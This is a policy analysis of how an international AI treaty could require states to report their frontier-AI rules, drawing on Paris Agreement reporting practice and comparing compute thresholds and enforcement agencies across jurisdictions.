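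States at first disagreed about whether they could be required to provide information about their climate pledges. Ajit's *Divergent views on information guidance on NDCs* covers the May 2017 talks in Bonn for Third World Network, an advocacy group that tends to side with developing countries but quotes delegations at length. Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Arab Group, accepted that providing information was a procedural obligation but denied that its content could be common or mandatory. China went further and argued that even a common format would violate the national character of the pledges, and that changing "may" to "shall" would look like an attempt to renegotiate the treaty. India said it was struggling to see how a mandatory requirement could fit the spirit of national determination. Switzerland answered that the treaty clearly required everyone to provide information, and the Caribbean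 states wanted answers under all the existing headings to be mandatory.

Nineteen months later the parties adopted "shall", but not a common format. Some had proposed attaching a standard table to each pledge, an option recorded in UNFCCC's *Preliminary material in preparation for the first iteration of the informal note* (2017). Annex I, however, is only a list of items, which each government can answer in any layout.

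An AI treaty meant to make policies comparable would need the part that the Paris negotiators left out, and the old objection persists. Chatterjee (2026), in *Parties clash over 'features' of nationally determined contributions*, reports that China told the Antalya talks that comparing pledges would be "intrusive". In the same statement, China praised the 2018 information rules for helping parties present their pledges transparently. A drafter who wants China to sign might therefore justify each question as necessary for understanding a state's policy, the ground given in Article 4.8, and leave the comparisons to readers.

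### Choosing the verb, the escape clause and the format

In treaty language, "shall" creates a duty and "should" makes a recommendation. In the Paris Agreement provisions that C2ES collected, a party "shall" communicate a pledge every five years, each new pledge "will" go beyond the last one, and developed countries "should" adopt targets for their whole economy. Broadly, the negotiators used stronger verbs for submitting a pledge than for its contents.

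When a state with no policy can answer a question truthfully, drafters have little reason to merely say that states "should" answer it. That wording would protect only governments that have an answer and prefer not to give it, and drafters can handle that case more openly by letting states mark an answer as withheld.

*"As applicable" or a nil return.* Shortly before the 2018 decision, C2ES's *Essential Elements of the Paris 'Rulebook'* (2018) defended "as applicable" as balancing international guidance with national discretion. Countries had made many types of pledges, and a country that had promised a set of policies could not state a percentage cut. The phrase probably also made "shall" easier for countries to accept.

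If states can leave a heading out, readers can't tell what an omission means. Suppose that 100 states file statements, of which 60 describe a coverage threshold and 40 omit the heading. Some of the 40 may have no threshold, some may have one but consider the question inapplicable, and some may have overlooked it. The reader knows only that between 60% and 100% of the states have a threshold. If every state had to either describe its threshold or write "none", the reader would know the exact figure.

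Conditional questions can deal with the variety of policies without leaving this gap. The 2017 negotiating material included a set of them. If a party had referred to a peak in emissions, for example, it would give the intended date; if it had measured its target against a forecast of business as usual, it would say whether that forecast was fixed or would change. The final decision has no such sequence, but it would suit AI well. A first question establishes whether a rule exists, and the follow-up questions apply only to states that answered yes. Each question would then have four permitted answers:

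- the information requested;
- "none", if the state has no such rule, body or date;
- "does not arise", if an earlier "none" makes the question meaningless;
- "withheld", with the reason.

A blank would always be a breach. Foreign ministries already know nil returns from the Biological Weapons Convention.

The Paris rules on accounting for a pledge require a party to explain why it has excluded any category of emissions, which means the government has to justify a policy choice. The equivalent for AI would be "explain why your rules do not cover internal deployment", which many governments would correctly read as criticism.

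Requiring reasons only for "withheld" is safer, but it leaves unclear why a state answered "none". A state may give that answer because no frontier developer operates there or because its government opposes regulation. A separate factual question about whether any frontier developer operates in the country would distinguish these cases without making the state defend a policy.

An answer can be a number, a fixed category or free text, and Annex I uses all three. A state reports its target as a number, chooses between the categories of single-year and multi-year target, and addresses fairness in free text. A number is best where a unit exists, as with days, dates and FLOP. Categories work where the possible answers are few and known in advance. Free text is useful mainly for explaining a number or a category.

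The answer options need to be worded as carefully as the verbs. If the options under "Who tests models before release?" are "the government", "an approved evaluator" and "the developer", a state where nobody has to test cannot answer. The list also needs "no requirement" and "other". "No requirement" should not read "no requirement yet", because "yet" implies that the state is expected to adopt one.

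The parties to the Paris Agreement put the duty to inform in the treaty and the list of items in a decision, so they can change the list without asking every parliament to ratify an amendment. They will start reviewing the list in 2027, with a view to a decision in 2028, ten years after they adopted it. That would be far too slow for AI. They also decide by consensus, so any determined group can block a change even when the legal form makes it easy, as the long stalemate over the features of national climate pledges shows.

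An AI treaty could divide the work in a similar way but amend faster. A possible clause:

A treaty could require each party to answer every question in an annex, and to answer "none" if it has no rule, body or date to report. It could also bar any question that presupposes that a party has, or ought to have, a particular policy. The parties could amend the annex by a two-thirds majority, and an amendment would take effect for all parties after twelve months.

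Large states may well refuse to let a majority write questions for them. The second paragraph is meant to make this easier to accept by limiting what the majority can ask. Letting objecting states keep the old version would be even easier to accept, but after a few amendments different states would be answering different forms.

The Paris parties accepted the duty in 2015, agreed on the list in 2018 and made the list binding only from each party's second pledge. To get the first answers sooner, an AI treaty should have its first Annex ready on the day it opens for signature.

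### Questions that presume a policy

"State your threshold" presumes that a threshold exists. State A, the invented country with two voluntary testing agreements and no statute, cannot truthfully give a figure. Its officials may leave the answer blank or write "the newest models of leading developers", which describes the agreements but reads like a rule. "State whether you have a threshold and, if so, its value" lets them truthfully answer "none".

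The same repair works elsewhere:

| Presumes a policy | Requires only an answer |
|---|---|
| Name the authority that enforces your rules on frontier AI. | State whether any public body has legal power to apply rules to frontier developers. If so, name it and cite the law. |
| List the risks that developers must assess before they release a frontier model. | State whether developers must assess risks before they release a frontier model. If so, list the risks and cite the rule. |
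| How many days before release must developers give the government their test results? | State whether developers must give a public body their test results before release. If so, how many days before? |

Even the versions on the right are not entirely neutral. "Before release" assumes that release is the moment that matters, so a state that regulates internal deployment would have nowhere to say so. "Legal power" puts a country that relies on voluntary cooperation in the "none" column, however well that cooperation works. Drafters cannot remove every such assumption, because a question has to be about something, but they can make sure that a state which rejects the assumption can still answer truthfully and has room to add a sentence.

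Some people would deliberately keep wording that presumes a policy exists. An official asked to "Name the authority" must either find one or explain to a minister why the space is empty, and that conversation might lead to a law. "State whether" lets a government answer "none" every two years without embarrassment. Those who think the danger from AI is close have the most reason to want the pressure of the first wording. At the climate talks in Antalya, the European Union, the United Kingdom, the small island states and the least developed countries pressed for features that would make pledges quantifiable and comparable, citing the urgency of warming beyond 1.5°C.

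Annex I offers some support for this view because some of its requirements presume a favourable answer. A party must state how, not whether, it considers its pledge fair and ambitious, and how the global stocktake informed the pledge. Of the 64 parties in UNFCCC's 2025 synthesis, 88% (about 56) said that the stocktake had informed their pledges, and 80% (about 51) gave information to support this. That is a respectable result for a leading question, but these parties filed early and may have been more diligent than the rest. More importantly, the treaty already obliges parties to let the stocktake inform their pledges, so the question presumed only what they had agreed to do.

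A treaty built on self-set AI policies has no such agreement behind it. A leading question would use the reporting form to introduce an obligation that states had declined to put in the treaty, and governments that noticed would stay out or answer evasively. The question might not achieve much even where governments complied. Egypt pointed out in Antalya that a party can adopt the most complicated features and "still have no ambition". Neutral wording also keeps the pressure on states without a policy, because they have to publish "none", and a factual follow-up could add a little more: "If none, state whether a bill on this subject is before the legislature."

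### Recognising an empty answer

Suppose the question is whether any public body can legally delay the release of a model and, if so, which one and under what law. Here are four invented replies:

> "The government has robust arrangements for overseeing advanced AI, and departments work closely together."

> "See the National AI Strategy."

> "Legislation now in preparation will establish a strong and independent regulator."

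> "The National Institute for AI Testing."

The first contains no fact that answers the question. The second only points to another document. The third is about the future, and the true answer today is "none". The fourth is the most likely to mislead because it looks complete, but it cites no law, and the institute may have no power to delay anything.

Verbs such as "consider" and "take into account" are another warning sign because they commit a government to little. In the 2025 climate pledges, 70% of parties considered how to make the move away from fossil fuels fair to workers and communities, but only 8% explicitly planned to monitor it.

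A secretariat can send all four replies back without taking a position on whether governments should be able to delay releases. It can make three kinds of checks.

The first is completeness, which means that every question has one of the permitted answers and every "yes" comes with the details requested. Even this depends on what counts as a current answer. The committee that oversees compliance with the Paris Agreement counts a party as having "maintained" a pledge if the public registry holds one whose time frame covers the present. UNFCCC's *PAICC17 Meeting Report* (2026) records that all 194 parties met that standard in July 2026, although 45 of them had not yet filed the new pledge due in February 2025. By 18 November, 167 parties had filed new pledges, up from 149, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft that the Antalya talks never adopted.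 An AI treaty should count a statement as current only if the government has filed or reconfirmed it since the last due date.

Sometimes it is unclear whether a document is meant as a statement. UNFCCC's *PAICC 15 Meeting Report* (2025) notes that some parties had sent in papers related to their pledges without describing the papers as pledges. The committee recommended that the secretariat ask those parties whether they were. A government that uploads its national AI strategy should likewise be asked whether the strategy is meant as its statement.

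The second check is whether a state's answers are consistent with each other. If State A answers that no public body has legal power over developers, and later that a ministry can block a release, one of the answers is wrong. If State B reports that its first mandatory test took place in 2025 under a law that took effect in 2026, the secretariat can ask about the dates. Fixed answer options make most of these checks simple enough to automate.

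The third is whether the link to each cited law opens, the law is in force, and the cited article contains the rule. If State B reports a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and the article says 10²⁵, the secretariat can point out the mismatch without implying that either threshold is better. Cases are harder when officials disagree about what a text means, such as whether a code of practice is binding. The secretariat can then publish its query next to the government's answer and leave the interpretation to readers.

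Getting a government to respond is a separate problem. Slides by Voigt, who co-chairs the Paris committee, show that it must take up missing submissions but only "may" act on inconsistencies. Acting on an inconsistency also requires the party's consent, and as of July 2026 the committee had not agreed on criteria for when one is serious enough. Neither procedure covers the answers to Annex I, because the first concerns whether a pledge is on file and the second concerns later progress reports. Twelve parties that had missed a pledge or a report had not replied to any of the committee's notices, and its members could not agree on whether to name them. A treaty can avoid that argument by having the secretariat automatically publish the date of every party's latest statement and the questions still open.

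## Stating which models and developers are covered

A treaty could neutrally ask each state whether it has a threshold and, if so, its value, but the answer would be only a number. The European Union would report 10²⁵ FLOP and California 10²⁶. Both answers would be accurate, but a developer halfway through a training run still could not tell whether either law applied to its model. The EU's figure creates a presumption, which a company may contest and the authorities may bypass. California's figure is part of a definition, and a company's revenue determines how many duties follow from it. The two governments also differ slightly on what counts as training.

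### What a government can measure

Training compute is the usual starting point because companies plan it before training begins, as Haydn Belfield explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Regulating by capability would be more direct, but governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it, when somebody may already have stolen or misused it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that compute conveniently combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, but acknowledge that it is an imperfect proxy.

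A compute threshold needs an accompanying rule about model type, because narrow systems can use a lot of compute too. The Commission uses 10²³ FLOP as a guide to which models are general-purpose, but in its examples, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to play chess or forecast the weather falls outside the rules.

Revenue tests exempt small companies. California and New York count gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, including that of affiliates. A start-up that trains one of the world's largest models in its first year of sales therefore can't meet the test until the following year at the earliest, and a laboratory that sells nothing never meets it. Some American legislators have preferred a test based on the cost of compute. A Michigan bill, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares with other American and European rules, would cover developers that spent over $5 million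 on one model and over $100 million on all their models in a year. As chips improve, $5 million buys more compute, so a fixed threshold exempts larger models each year.

The number of users measures how many people a fault could affect. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. User numbers can't be used to assess a model that its developer keeps in-house.

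The AI Act also has a capability test, which formally takes precedence over the compute threshold. A model poses "systemic risk", and its provider has the strictest duties, if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard rises as the technology advances, but a company cannot be sure in advance whether its model will meet it.

Finally, an authority can designate a particular model as covered. The European Commission can do this for a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Designation can cover a small but dangerous model, but outsiders cannot predict when an authority will use it.

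### The lines in late 2026

| Jurisdiction | Compute line | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10²⁵ FLOP for the strictest duties; 10²³ FLOP as a guide to which models are general-purpose | Capability; designation |
| California | 10²⁶ operations | Annual revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties |
| New York, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Annual revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties |
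| South Korea | 10²⁶ FLOP | Sales and user numbers decide which foreign companies need a local representative |
| China | None | Whether a company offers the service to the public in mainland China |
| United Kingdom | None | None in law; testing depends on agreements with developers |

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise the EU's compute threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. By April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). EU legislators amended the AI Act in 2026, but the rules for general-purpose models continued to apply as planned, according to the National Law Review. The EU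 does not seem to have set a new threshold since.

California and New York use nearly identical definitions, found in AGORA's archived online copy of *California SB 53* (2025) and in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment replaced an earlier test that also required a model to have cost more than $100 million in compute.

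Both states' laws have two tiers. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish a basic report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. Only a "large frontier developer", with revenue above $500 million, must also publish a full safety framework and summarise its risk assessments. The lower tier is easy to miss. CSIS describes California's law as covering only models whose developers meet the revenue test, but according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, developers who reach only the compute threshold must still publish a high-level report. Officials filling in a one-line answer could also merge the tiers, so the form should have a separate row for each.

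South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the number to a decree, which put it at 10²⁶ FLOP of cumulative training compute.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI define coverage by type of service, not model size. They apply to services that a company offers to the public in mainland China, and providers whose services could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures do not cover an organisation that develops a model without offering it to the public, even if the model is the largest in the country. If the reporting form accepted only a FLOP figure, China would appear to have no rules on coverage, so the form must also accept "type of service" as an answer.

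The United Kingdom would answer "none", and so would the US federal government unless it also reported the state laws.

Even a crude version of the question separates the five regimes well. If the United States reports the figure its states use, it and South Korea would answer 10²⁶, China and the United Kingdom would answer "none", and the fifth regime would answer 10²⁵. These answers distinguish eight of the ten possible pairs, compared with six for a yes-or-no question about whether a threshold exists. China and the United Kingdom clearly have different policies despite giving the same answer, and only the further fields can show that difference.

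### The lines in treaty proposals

Proposals for international limits vary far more than national laws do. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare, four specify a threshold:

| Proposal | Licence or monitoring from | Ban from |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Not specified | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
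| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |

The thresholds for the bans differ by a factor of a thousand. The strictest ban would prohibit training any model that reaches the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, while the most lenient would let a licensed developer train a model with up to ten times the Californian threshold.

Two of the proposals also limit speed, measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, roughly the peak speed of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and Aguirre's limit is 10²⁰ FLOP/s. People often confuse FLOP/s with FLOP, the total number of operations. CSIS, for instance, spells out the FLOPs in training thresholds as operations per second. A treaty's reporting form should therefore print the unit beside the box where states enter each figure.

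Scher and colleagues would separately ban further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of their limit for a whole model. They treat modifying an existing model as a danger in its own right, which no national threshold in the table above does as directly.

The low lines are much harder to police. The Commission's guidelines include a formula for estimating compute from hardware:

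*compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved*

An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation, the rate in the Commission's examples, 10,000 H100s would need about 234 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A thousand would reach 10²⁵ in the same time, and a hundred would reach 10²⁴. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites and other methods can find most sites with 10,000 chips if nobody tries to hide the sites, but a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with no distinctive cooling equipment. Enforcing a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore require tracking chips and finding hidden ones, which a duty to report thresholds does not require.

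### Working out whether a model is above the line

For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, a common approximation is

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it is trained on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

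Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

*6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP*

This is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Suppose the developer then uses another 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for later training, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good attempts. The total becomes 1.06 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is just above California's threshold if later training counts toward it.

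In California and New York it does. The 10²⁶ figure includes the original run and any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The Commission also includes later training and, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. It adds some details that the American definitions lack:

- A developer that generates its own practice data must count the compute for all of it, including data it throws away, unless the data is publicly accessible.
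- Compute for safety evaluations and for failed experiments does not count.
- If the model learned from a larger model, the compute that went into training the larger one does not count.

The rule on whether to count compute used to generate training text could decide this case. If 10²⁵ of the 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP went into generating such text and a government left that out, the total would drop to 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, putting the model back under 10²⁶.

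| What the government counts | Total | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first training run only | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| All training except generating practice data | 9.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| All training | 1.06 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

Measurement error adds to the difficulty. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so the true figure behind a reported 1.06 × 10²⁶ could be anywhere from about 7.4 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. An honest developer could not be certain which side of California's threshold it was on. Few models will be this close to a threshold, but a company with a reason to stay under one can aim just below it.

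The formula also gives the wrong answer if someone uses the wrong parameter count. Many large models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters on each token. If a model used a tenth of its parameters at a time, its compute would be roughly a tenth of what its total size suggests. Outsiders who know only the advertised size can therefore overestimate its compute by a factor of ten, which is as large as the gap between the European and Californian thresholds.

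### Modified and distilled models

The example so far assumes that one company did all the training. If a second company does the later training on the finished 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP model, EU law may treat that company as a provider in its own right. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at one third of the original model's training compute, which is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP here. Adding 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would far exceed that, but most companies that adapt a model for their own customers would use far less. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that fallback figures apply when the second company cannot know or estimate the original compute.

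The American definitions have no such fraction. Suppose a company downloads a model that took 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 2% more. The total is 1.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On one reading of the Californian text, the company is now a frontier developer and must publish reports and disclose incidents. On another, only the compute that the company itself used counts, and that is far below the threshold. In Europe, the same company would clearly not count as a new provider. A developer that works in both places needs to know about this difference, which it could not learn from the two thresholds alone.

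Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model (the student) on the output of a large one (the teacher), causes more trouble. The student acquires many of the teacher's abilities at a fraction of the cost. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens to train a student with 30 billion parameters. Training the student takes 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the Commission's rules, the compute used to generate the text counts toward the student's total if the text stays private, but the compute used to train the teacher does not. The student's total is therefore 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly below the European threshold. If the developer had generated twice as much text and discarded half of it, the total would be 1.78 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold,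 even though the student's training would be the same.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered models distilled from frontier models if their compute cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. The amended version dropped that clause. CSIS thinks legislators probably realised that other techniques might produce small, powerful models that the clause would miss. That worry is reasonable, but the law now has no special rule for small models of any kind.

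### The fields a state would fill in

These differences translate into eight fields. Here is how the European Union and New York might fill them in for their strictest tier, with New York's answers as of January 2027:

| Field | European Union | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Training compute, capability, designation | Training compute |
| Value | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption that the provider can contest | Above 10²⁶ operations, as a fixed definition |
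| Counting rule | All compute that adds to capability, with listed exceptions | First training run and later training |
| Modified and distilled models | New provider above one third of original compute; teacher's training does not count | Later training counts; no rule on distillation |
| Developer test | None | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Exemptions | Military and national security; research before market release | Academic research at accredited universities in the state; a public research consortium |
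| Internal deployment | Partly; lawyers disagree about how far | Yes |
| Models and developers now covered | From companies' notifications | From companies' filings |

The second field has to record the threshold's legal effect as well as its value, because readers who saw only the value would take the EU's rule to be simply ten times stricter. A European provider above the threshold can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, although the Commission will not accept safety measures as a reason to exclude a model. New York gives developers no such procedure.

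A state can report its exemptions by ticking categories: military or national security use, research, open weights (models whose parameters anyone may download) and other. The answers take little effort to give and can change how states compare. Two states may both set a threshold of 10²⁶, but if one exempts open weights, only the other's safety rules cover models that anyone can download and modify. The EU relaxes some documentation duties for open models unless they pose systemic risk. New York's list of exceptions does not mention open weights.

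Military exemptions are common but take different forms. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and South Korea has a similar exclusion. New York and California exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, so someone looking for an exemption clause could miss it. Governments will resist any question about what their armed forces are training, so the treaty should require states to report only whether their civilian laws exempt those forces, which is already public.

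Internal deployment needs its own field because some laws apply only when a model is released, while others apply regardless. California and New York define a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or started training a frontier model, whether or not they release it. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. China's measures cover only services offered to the public.

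It is hard to say whether EU law covers models used only in-house. The AI Act's duties fall on companies that place a model on the Union market, which seems to exclude in-house models, but a recital exempts purely internal use only where it is not essential for providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope because they never released it. She opens with the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI says an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role. The form should allow the answer "in part", with a sentence on where the boundary lies, because "yes" and "no" would both be misleading for the EU.

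State A, with its two voluntary agreements, has little to write in most of these fields. If "agreement with developers" is one of the permitted measures, State A can select it, enter "none" for the value and report two developers in the last field. That is the only field where the answers for State A's policy and State B's statute are in the same unit.

### Whether to ask how many models are covered

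A count of the models and developers covered would let states compare rules based on compute, revenue, capability or type of service, even though these measures cannot be converted into one another. It would also show when a rule applies to nobody, such as a strict law in a country where no company trains large models, and when a threshold has become outdated. If a threshold covered three models at the last report and now covers thirty, the legislature may still want to keep it, but the policy has become much broader.

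Outsiders cannot easily work out which models exceed a compute threshold. In May 2026, according to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Anthropic's Mythos, which had alarmed the White House a month earlier by finding thousands of software vulnerabilities, was not one of the three. Either it took less compute than GPT-4.5, a much older model, or nobody outside the company had enough information for an estimate. Governments are better placed because some already require developers to report to them. European providers must notify the Commission when a model reaches the threshold or when they know it will, and New York's large developers must file a disclosure statement with a state office before they can operate there.

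However, there are good reasons to leave the field out. Some governments will not know the count because their laws do not require registration. Reporting it can also reveal commercial secrets. If a country has two developers and its count of covered models rises from four to five before either has announced anything, competitors learn that a large training run is under way.

Jurisdictions also differ on what counts as one model. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, however many versions it sells. California requires a new report for every "substantially modified version", so an official there might reasonably count five models where the Commission counts one. Adding national totals together could count the same model more than once, since it may be subject to rules in the EU, California and New York. The worst problem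 may be that people would take a long list of models as a sign of strict regulation, when it mostly reflects the size of the country's market.

On balance, this field is worth including in a narrower form. A state would report how many developers and released models its rules cover on a fixed date, counting all versions from one pre-training run as one model. Leaving out unreleased models protects most of the secrets but misses some of the systems that matter most. The EU has already accepted the principle, since the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets. This is the only field where states would need to be allowed to answer "not known", because other governments would want to know if a state could not count the companies subject to its own law.

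### If compute stops tracking risk

Belfield explicitly assumed in his proposals that progress would continue to come largely from more compute. He accepted that the proposals would be much less compelling if big improvements in algorithms or distributed training proved this wrong. Critics of compute thresholds think such improvements are proving the assumption wrong.

A model can now reason at length before it answers, which uses compute that no training threshold includes. For example, a 400-billion-parameter model that uses about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token needs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for a 500-token answer. If it first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, the total rises to about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, two hundred times as much, and it may solve problems that it would otherwise fail, though its training compute is unchanged. The AI Act counts only computation that improves a model before deployment, so a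 company could make a released model considerably more capable by letting it reason for longer, without bringing it any closer to the Act's compute threshold.

Distillation also weakens the link between training compute and capability, because it can produce a capable model below the threshold, like the student model just under 10²⁵ FLOP. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier Californian bill in 2024, he similarly warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered, or more so, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. The legislature partly accepted this point in SB 53, which found that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

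People who accept that the compute thresholds are outdated disagree about which way to move them. Koopmanschap and Barten want to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, and they reason that the threshold must fall over time because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to build such a model. France and Germany wanted the EU's threshold to rise so that it would cover only the leading companies, because the frontier has advanced and 10²⁵ FLOP now covers companies well behind it.

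A treaty that only requires disclosure does not have to settle how well a compute threshold tracks danger, because thresholds can be compared either way. If two laws count compute in the same way and have the same exemptions, a law with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covers every model that a law with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP covers, and some others. Developers also have to know the threshold for as long as it is in the law.

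Compute also has advantages that other measures lack. California's legislature has told officials who review its definitions to favour tests that are simple, that companies can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets the first two criteria well and the third moderately well. A capability test, almost by definition, cannot be applied before training, and governments have no agreed way to run one.

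The reply is weaker for readers who want to know how well a country protects itself. If small distilled models become the main source of danger, a table of compute thresholds will still be accurate and comparable but will be of little help to these readers, and the element will start to fail the requirement that the answer change some reader's decision. Replacing compute with a vaguer measure would not solve this. A better remedy is to ask each state whether anyone can apply its rules to a model below the threshold without new legislation and, if so, whether they have ever done it. The Commission has that power. California considered and abandoned a weaker version, in which the Attorney General would have reported developers of such models to the legislature.

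## Naming the responsible agencies and their powers

A coverage threshold matters only if somebody can act when a developer crosses it. Most governments with any AI policy could name an agency that deals with frontier models, but the name would not tell a reader what the agency can do. It may do one or more of three jobs:

- A contact point answers letters from companies, other governments and the treaty's secretariat, or passes them on.
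- A testing institute examines models and employs people who understand them.
- A competent authority has legal power over developers, for instance to demand information or stop a release.

In June 2026 the United States used different offices to test AI models and to restrict access to them. The main federal testers work at a small centre in the Commerce Department, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's page under its new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government and says that it works through voluntary agreements. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary used export control law to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends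 Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department ended the measure on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The centre seems to have tested the models days before the decision, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that the results had little influence on it. Nobody in the government or the companies is legally required to listen to the centre. A foreign official who had contacted only the centre would have reached people who knew the models well but could not say whether the government would block them.

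### Who does which job in late 2026

| Jurisdiction | Contact point | Testing institute | Who can demand information | Who can stop or restrict a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Office | AI Office, with outside experts | European Commission | European Commission |
| United States (federal) | CAISSI, for industry | CAISSI | No general power | Commerce Department, through export controls |
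| California | Office of Emergency Services, for incidents | None | That office receives the reports the law requires | Nobody |
| New York, from January 2027 | Office in the Department of Financial Services | None | The same office | Nobody, on safety grounds |
| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | AI Safety Institute | The ministry | The ministry, if a company breaks the law |
| China | Cyberspace Administration | Several institutes | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries | The same bodies |
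| United Kingdom | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | AI Security Institute | Nobody | Nobody |

The EU comes closest to having one body responsible for everything. Article 88 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, gives the Commission exclusive power over general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to its AI Office. The office has been able to compel companies since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers: to demand documents, to evaluate a model (with access to its source code if necessary), and to require changes. Under the third, the Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *Article 93*). The Act calls this a request, but a provider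 that refuses can be fined. In practice, the Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", described in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

California and New York have responsible agencies but no testing institute. In California, developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. New York's amended law creates an office within the state's financial regulator and gives the power to sue to its Attorney General. Neither state can block a model's release on the grounds that the model is too dangerous.

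South Korea's AI Basic Act lets the science ministry investigate companies and order them to stop or correct a violation, while the AI Safety Institute, part of a government research institute, does the technical work. In China, the Cyberspace Administration leads, but it issued the 2023 measures on generative AI jointly with six other government bodies, which share enforcement. Providers must explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request. Many services must register before opening to the public, so officials can also delay a launch by withholding registration.

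The British institute has no legal powers, yet it may be the most useful of these bodies to a foreign tester. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by its American counterpart. The UK also coordinates the international network of testing institutes, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. A national statement should name the testing institute separately, because a lack of legal powers is a poor guide to technical skill.

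### What happened when governments had to name an authority

For decades, treaties have required states to name a responsible body. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires each party to designate a National Authority and notify the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty. The Convention defines the National Authority as a national point of contact and lists no powers it must have. A separate paragraph requires each party to pass laws that apply the ban on chemical weapons to people and companies on its territory.

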